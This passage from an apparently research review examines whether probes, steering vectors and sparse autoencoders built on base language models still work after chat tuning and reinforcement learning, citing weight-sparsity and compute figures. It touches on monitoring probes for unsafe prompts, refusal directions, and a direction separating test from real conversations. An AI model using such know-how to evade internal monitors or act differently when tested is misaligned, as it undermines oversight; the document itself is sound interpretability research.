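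|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT and Instruct | High | 77.7–98.9% accuracy, from 2.3 points below to 3.8 above the model's own probe | Du and colleagues |
| True statements | Mistral-7B, Instruct | – | 76.3–98.9% accuracy, from 0.2 points below to 4.7 above | Du and colleagues |
| Unsafe prompts | Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 models | 0.83–0.96 | AUC of 0.872–0.938, 0.010–0.027 below the model's own probe | Tsatsos |
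| Harmful prompts | Eight base–instruct comparisons | – | AUC within 0.006 of its value on the base model | Shire and Kim |
| Refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT and Instruct | Very low | Refusals on harmless prompts: 0.85 and 0.08, against 1.00 with the model's own direction | Du and colleagues |
| Test or real conversation | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | 0.72 and 0.83 | – | Heidari and colleagues |
| Explaining by analogy | Seven pairs | 0.17–0.55 at the same layer | – | *From Geometry to Behavior* |
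| Sycophancy and other behaviours | Llama 2 7B | Near 1 at first, then lower; about 0.9 near layer 11 for some | – | *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat* |
| Differences between roles | Gemma 2 27B | 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 | – | *The Assistant Axis* |

The difference between Du and colleagues' results for refusal and truthfulness fits the prediction. The refusal direction changed, while the truthfulness direction stayed similar. Developers train chat models to refuse, but they have less reason to change how a model represents whether a city is in a given country. The two tests used different prompt formats, though, and only the truthfulness test used a probe.

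Probes for unsafe prompts are the best evidence against a strong version of the prediction. Safety training targets the distinction between safe and unsafe prompts, yet probes trained on base models lost little or no performance on chat models. They did slightly worse than new probes in all four of Tsatsos's chat models, while Du and colleagues' truthfulness probes matched new ones on average. This difference is in the direction the prediction implies, but it is small and could come from the type of probe. Tsatsos fitted his probes by logistic regression, which can exploit finer details of one model's activations than a difference between averages can.

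How far a direction rotates doesn't depend on what the training targets, either. Tsatsos compared each chat model with a version of the same base model trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning training had no obvious safety target, but it rotated the safety direction more than chat tuning did in all four model families (30.5° to 35.1°, compared with 17.1° to 33.6°). He also computed 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". In the reasoning models, these rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more. This suggests that heavy training can rotate most directions by a similar angle. Measuring the same controls in the chat models would test this more directly, since chat tuning does target safety.

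Cosines are a weak basis for the comparison in any case. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared ordinary cosines between truth probes with a version weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1,w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma\, w_2}}$$

The cosine between two probes, weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations, equals the correlation between the probes' scores on the test data, so it ignores differences in directions along which the data doesn't vary. When probes were transferred between kinds of statement within one model, ordinary cosines explained 56% of the variance in how well they transferred, and weighted cosines explained 98%. The same reasoning applies to a base probe and a chat probe if $\Sigma$ is computed from the chat model's activations.

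The results might better fit a distinction between the text a model has read and the response it is about to give. The base directions that transferred well describe the text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is unsafe. The directions for refusal and explaining by analogy, which concern the response, matched poorly. This would make sense, because chat tuning changes responses much more than it changes the meaning of the input. It would also explain why a chat model can keep the base model's direction for unsafe prompts and still acquire a new direction for refusing them.

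This explanation was formed after the results were known and rests on only a few concepts. It is also hard to separate from the effect of format, because the successful probe transfers all used plain text, while the refusal test used templates and the analogy study may have too. Running Tsatsos's probes on the same prompts inside a chat template would help separate the two explanations. If the probes still worked, format alone would not be enough to stop a direction that describes the input from carrying over.

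## Whether the evidence holds for heavily post-trained frontier models

Most of the cosines, probe tests and SAE comparisons come from open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. A few studies used larger ones, such as Gemma 2 27B, Olmo 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the chat models had only a short round of SFT, and many developers disclosed little about how they post-trained the others. Outsiders can't make these comparisons for closed frontier models, because they would need the weights of both the base model and the final model.

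Developers also do much more training between those two models than they used to. Many now add long reinforcement learning runs on tasks with checkable answers, and small changes at several stages can add up. Suppose there are five stages, the activations after each have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with those from the stage before, and all the changes are perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between the first and last models is then about 0.90, and the difference between their activations is 44% of an activation's length, compared with 20% after one stage.

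### The share of compute spent on post-training

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the most exact public figures for training compute. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours, context extension 119,000, and post-training 5,000, about 0.2% of the pretraining figure. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning from its R1 models into V3, so the 5,000 hours probably exclude the reinforcement learning that produced that reasoning. For the later DeepSeek-V3.2, the company budgeted more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, over 50 times V3's share.

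In its July 2025 announcement, *Grok 4*, xAI described reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before. The announcement doesn't give the compute used for reinforcement learning as a share of that used for pretraining, so the two amounts may not have been equal. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the tenfold increase is relative to the reinforcement learning for Grok 3. That increase could have raised the share from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, or from 10% to 100%. xAI also said it would keep scaling up reinforcement learning, so the share may be higher in its later models.

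*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, says that SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took about nine days for the 32B model. This elapsed time can't be converted into a share of compute, because the developers ran each stage several times with different settings and devoted proportionally more resources to evaluating checkpoints. Pretraining still used most of the GPU hours.

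More compute doesn't necessarily produce a proportionally larger internal change. In reinforcement learning, part of the compute goes to generating attempts, which doesn't change the weights, and the steps that do change them are small. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models at a learning rate of 0.000003 and found that rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. Results from lightly trained chat models may be out of date because compute has grown, but we can't tell by how much from that growth alone.

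### Conversation data in base models

A model labeled "base" may have been pretrained on many conversations. Galichin and colleagues give this as the reason their base SAEs lost almost no accuracy on Qwen2.5 chat models. If they are right, Qwen's base models had already undergone part of the change that post-training makes in other models.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on ordinary web text, then continues pretraining with conversations mixed in, and releases the result as the base model. The activations before and after this second phase have a cosine of 0.85. Post-training then produces the chat model, whose activations have a cosine of 0.99 with those of the released base model. If the two changes are perpendicular, the cosine between the web-text model's activations and the chat model's is about 0.84. The difference between the released base model and the chat model is 14% of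 an activation's length, while the difference between the web-text model and the chat model is 56%.

High similarity between the released base and chat models can't support the claim that learning to be a chat assistant barely changes a model's representations if much of that learning happened before the base model's release. This doesn't affect someone who wants to reuse a probe, because they would train it on the released base model anyway.

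Galichin and colleagues didn't test their explanation, and massive activations could also explain the result. Qwen2.5 models have very large ones, and in some models with large values in the middle layers, one or two directions hold up to 90% of the variance. If those directions hold 90% and an SAE reconstructs them well in both models, an increase of 10 percentage points in the unexplained share of the remaining variance raises the total unexplained share by only 1 point. Qwen's SAEs would then seem to transfer almost perfectly regardless of the pretraining data, unless the researchers excluded the tokens with massive activations.

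Developers who keep pretraining checkpoints could test the explanation directly by training one SAE on a checkpoint from just before the conversations entered the data and another on the finished base model, then applying both to the chat model. If the earlier SAE did much worse, and the difference remained after excluding massive activations, the later part of pretraining would account for much of the similarity. To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the other late data, developers would need a second run without the conversations.

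### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

The best argument that heavy post-training still changes little comes from comparing weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. Only about 6% to 15% of weights stayed the same after SFT.

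DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most relevant case, because DeepSeek trained it from the DeepSeek-V3 base model using only reinforcement learning, for over 8,000 steps. Training left 86% of its weights unchanged.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on other models with a stricter test for whether a weight had changed. The table combines results from both papers.

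| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 base | Reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 86.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | DPO | 81.4% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | DPO | 95.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 91.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B base | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 68.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
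| Qwen3-14B base | SFT on mathematics | 18.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long reinforcement learning on mixed tasks (ProRL v2) | 36.3% | Zhu and colleagues |

The stricter test matters because these models store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. For a weight of 0.001, the next bfloat16 number is about 0.0000076 away, so the weight could move a full step and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight, and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%.

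Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, the two ProRL checkpoints had the smallest share of unchanged weights, at 36% to 38%, after more than 3,000 training steps. Three other models trained from the same starting point had 46% to 54%. The ProRL data was also more varied, so training duration might not explain all of the extra change. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell during reinforcement learning in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters.

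Mukherjee and colleagues expect this decline to level off. In one run, the share of unchanged weights settled at around 80%, and R1-Zero kept a similar share after more than 20 times as many steps. The ProRL results make a leveling-off less certain, although R1-Zero is a much larger model and the two figures come from different tests. If the decline continues, results from short runs would understate how much a frontier developer's reinforcement learning changes a model.

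### Rounding and the source of the training text

Many of the unchanged weights did receive updates, but the updates were too small to change the stored values after rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next.

For example, a weight of 0.01 has to change by roughly 0.00004 before its bfloat16 value changes. A typical step at the learning rate Zhu and colleagues used is about 0.000003, so changing that value takes around 13 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which these steps accumulate, so a long run can change weights that a short run doesn't. Raising the learning rate has a similar effect, and most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues did so.

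A weight change lost to rounding has no effect on the released model's activations. But rounding also makes the number of unchanged weights depend partly on the learning rate and the number format, so this count doesn't reliably measure how much the model has learned.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the source of the training text matters most. A model already assigns high probability to its own outputs, so training on them requires only a small adjustment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept 91.2% of its weights unchanged after SFT on its own selected answers. In two other models, DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only 6.8% to 7.7% unchanged. These comparisons relied partly on public checkpoints, whose learning rates may also have differed, so they don't rule out rounding as the main cause.

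The two explanations lead to different predictions for frontier models. If the source of the text matters most, even very long reinforcement learning may change few weights, while SFT on another model's answers will change many. If the learning rate and number of steps matter most, enough reinforcement learning will change most weights. Training two copies of a model with identical settings, one on its own text and the other on another model's text, would help distinguish these explanations.

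Findings also differ on where the changes occur. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread almost evenly across the layers, while *Sparsity Curse* reports that most were in the intermediate layers, where people often place probes.

### Why changing few weights can still move every activation

Each coordinate of a layer's output depends on many weights. If a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, then changing the matrix by $\Delta W$ changes the $i$-th output by

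$$\Delta y_i = \sum_j \Delta W_{ij}\, x_j$$

If the 14% of weights that changed in R1-Zero are spread evenly, a matrix with 4,096 columns has about 573 changed weights for each output coordinate, so every coordinate of the output changes. If the individual changes are also equally large and have random signs, the output moves about 37% (the square root of 0.14) as far as it would if every weight had changed.

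The overall change can also be much larger if the individual changes reinforce each other. Du and colleagues made the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B refuse every harmless prompt in their test by adding one vector to its activations. The vector has 4,096 numbers, while the model has 8 billion weights. Training could produce a similar shift by changing a tiny fraction of those weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the weight changes had almost full rank, above 99% of the maximum in four models, so almost any input direction produces some change in the output. The change may still be small, because a matrix with many scattered non-zero entries usually has nearly full rank even if the entries are tiny.

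Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence for a small effect. Every weight matrix has principal directions, along which it amplifies its input most. Reinforcement learning rotated these directions less than SFT did, and it mostly changed weights that contribute less to them. This suggests that reinforcement learning also disturbs activations less, but the paper's evidence concerns weights, and small changes can build up over many layers.

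The few direct measurements of activations conflict. Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed activations in Tsatsos's preliminary test but changed them a lot in Nabi's comparison. Both studies used models much smaller than frontier models.

### Reasoning models and their base models

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and training them accounts for much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models already have the skills that reasoning models use. They compared nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

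The researchers used a very small SAE to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or changing approach. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model's output towards what the reasoning model would generate. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generates the solution. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activation selects a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

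For the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. It added vectors at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained with SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, the paper's stated average is 11%, though the results in its table average about 8%. For QwQ-32B, which had SFT on reasoning examples and then reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 20% of the gap.

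The hybrid's improvement depended on the trained vectors. In tests on two of the pairs, it closed about 77% of the gap when it used them, but scored below the base model when it used random vectors of the same length.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. This supports the broader idea that fine-tuning preserves existing capabilities, but the result looks stronger for small models than for large ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

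| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on R1's reasoning | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
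| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

The share is high for the smallest model partly because reinforcement learning had improved it by only 9 points. Reinforcement learning improved the two largest models trained with it by 24 and 35 points, and the hybrid missed 40% to 50% of that gain. The pattern was similar on the other competition problems but not on the easier GSM8K questions, where the 32B hybrid closed 94% of the gap. The difference could come from skills that the larger models learned in training, or from a few vectors being too crude to guide a long solution.

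The hybrid also depends on the reasoning model to identify where to intervene and to select the category, and the researchers trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's tokens. Some of what that model learned from reinforcement learning could therefore reach the base model through the vectors. A stricter test would use vectors computed only from the base model's own text.

All four models trained purely by reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5 base models. According to Galichin and colleagues, the pretraining data for this family contained many conversations. The base models could therefore have learned to check their work or change approach from material that another developer would save for post-training. Repeating the experiment on a base model trained without such material would show how much the result depends on Qwen.

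QwQ-32B is probably a better guide to frontier models than the four trained by reinforcement learning alone, since developers commonly use SFT before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had both. On this evidence, SFT may have a larger effect than reinforcement learning on how well tools from a base model transfer, even though reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute. Consistent with this, Tsatsos found that SFT on reasoning examples rotated the safety direction much more than reinforcement learning alone did.

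But the hybrid's poor results for QwQ and the distilled models don't prove that SFT created new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding vectors may work less well for those models. Because they measured whether the base model could imitate the reasoning model, their results also don't show how similar the two models' activations are or whether an old probe would still work.

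### Open models with a checkpoint from every stage

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were released with intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can measure the effects of each post-training stage separately. In Tülu 3, DPO left most of the weights from SFT unchanged, and the unchanged share was larger in the 70B model than in the 8B. Larger models may need smaller changes, or the difference may come from the learning rate, which developers often lower for larger models.

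Heidari and colleagues identified a direction in Olmo 3 that distinguishes a test from a real conversation. It barely moved after SFT, although its effect on the model kept growing. That stability may not extend to models trained with far more reinforcement learning, because Olmo 3's post-training took days and a direction could still drift over a much longer run. Researchers could check whether the changes level off by continuing Olmo 3's reinforcement learning well past its normal end and testing the same probes at regular intervals. The probes would have to cover several concepts and run on both plain text and the chat template.

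Narrow fine-tuning experiments are a poor substitute for studying heavily post-trained frontier models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that they may not represent even ordinary chat tuning, and a frontier developer's reinforcement learning can cover a wider range of tasks than chat tuning does. xAI, for instance, expanded its checkable training data from mainly mathematics and code to many more domains.

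### What is missing for frontier models

None of these studies compared activations in a closed frontier model before and after post-training. The evidence on activations comes from smaller open models, while studies and reports closest to the frontier cover compute and weights. xAI's announcement, for example, reports benchmark scores but no measurements of Grok 4's weights or activations.

A developer could fill the gap without releasing the models. It would run the same texts through its base model, the model after SFT and the final model, then publish the centred cosines at several layers, along with the cosines between unrelated texts. It could also report how well probes trained on the base model work at each later stage with their old thresholds, and how they compare with new probes trained at that stage. The results would be easier to interpret if the developer disclosed how much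 conversation and reasoning data the base model was trained on.

Outsiders can run a similar test on DeepSeek-V3 base and R1-Zero, since the weights of both are public. The models' size makes this expensive, and R1-Zero is no longer close to the frontier. But R1-Zero had no SFT, so the comparison would isolate the effect of long reinforcement learning on a very large model. If base-model probes ranked inputs as well in R1-Zero as in the base model, it would be much harder to argue that reinforcement learning at scale breaks them. If the probes failed, the fact that 86% of the weights stayed the same would be weak evidence that the representations did too.
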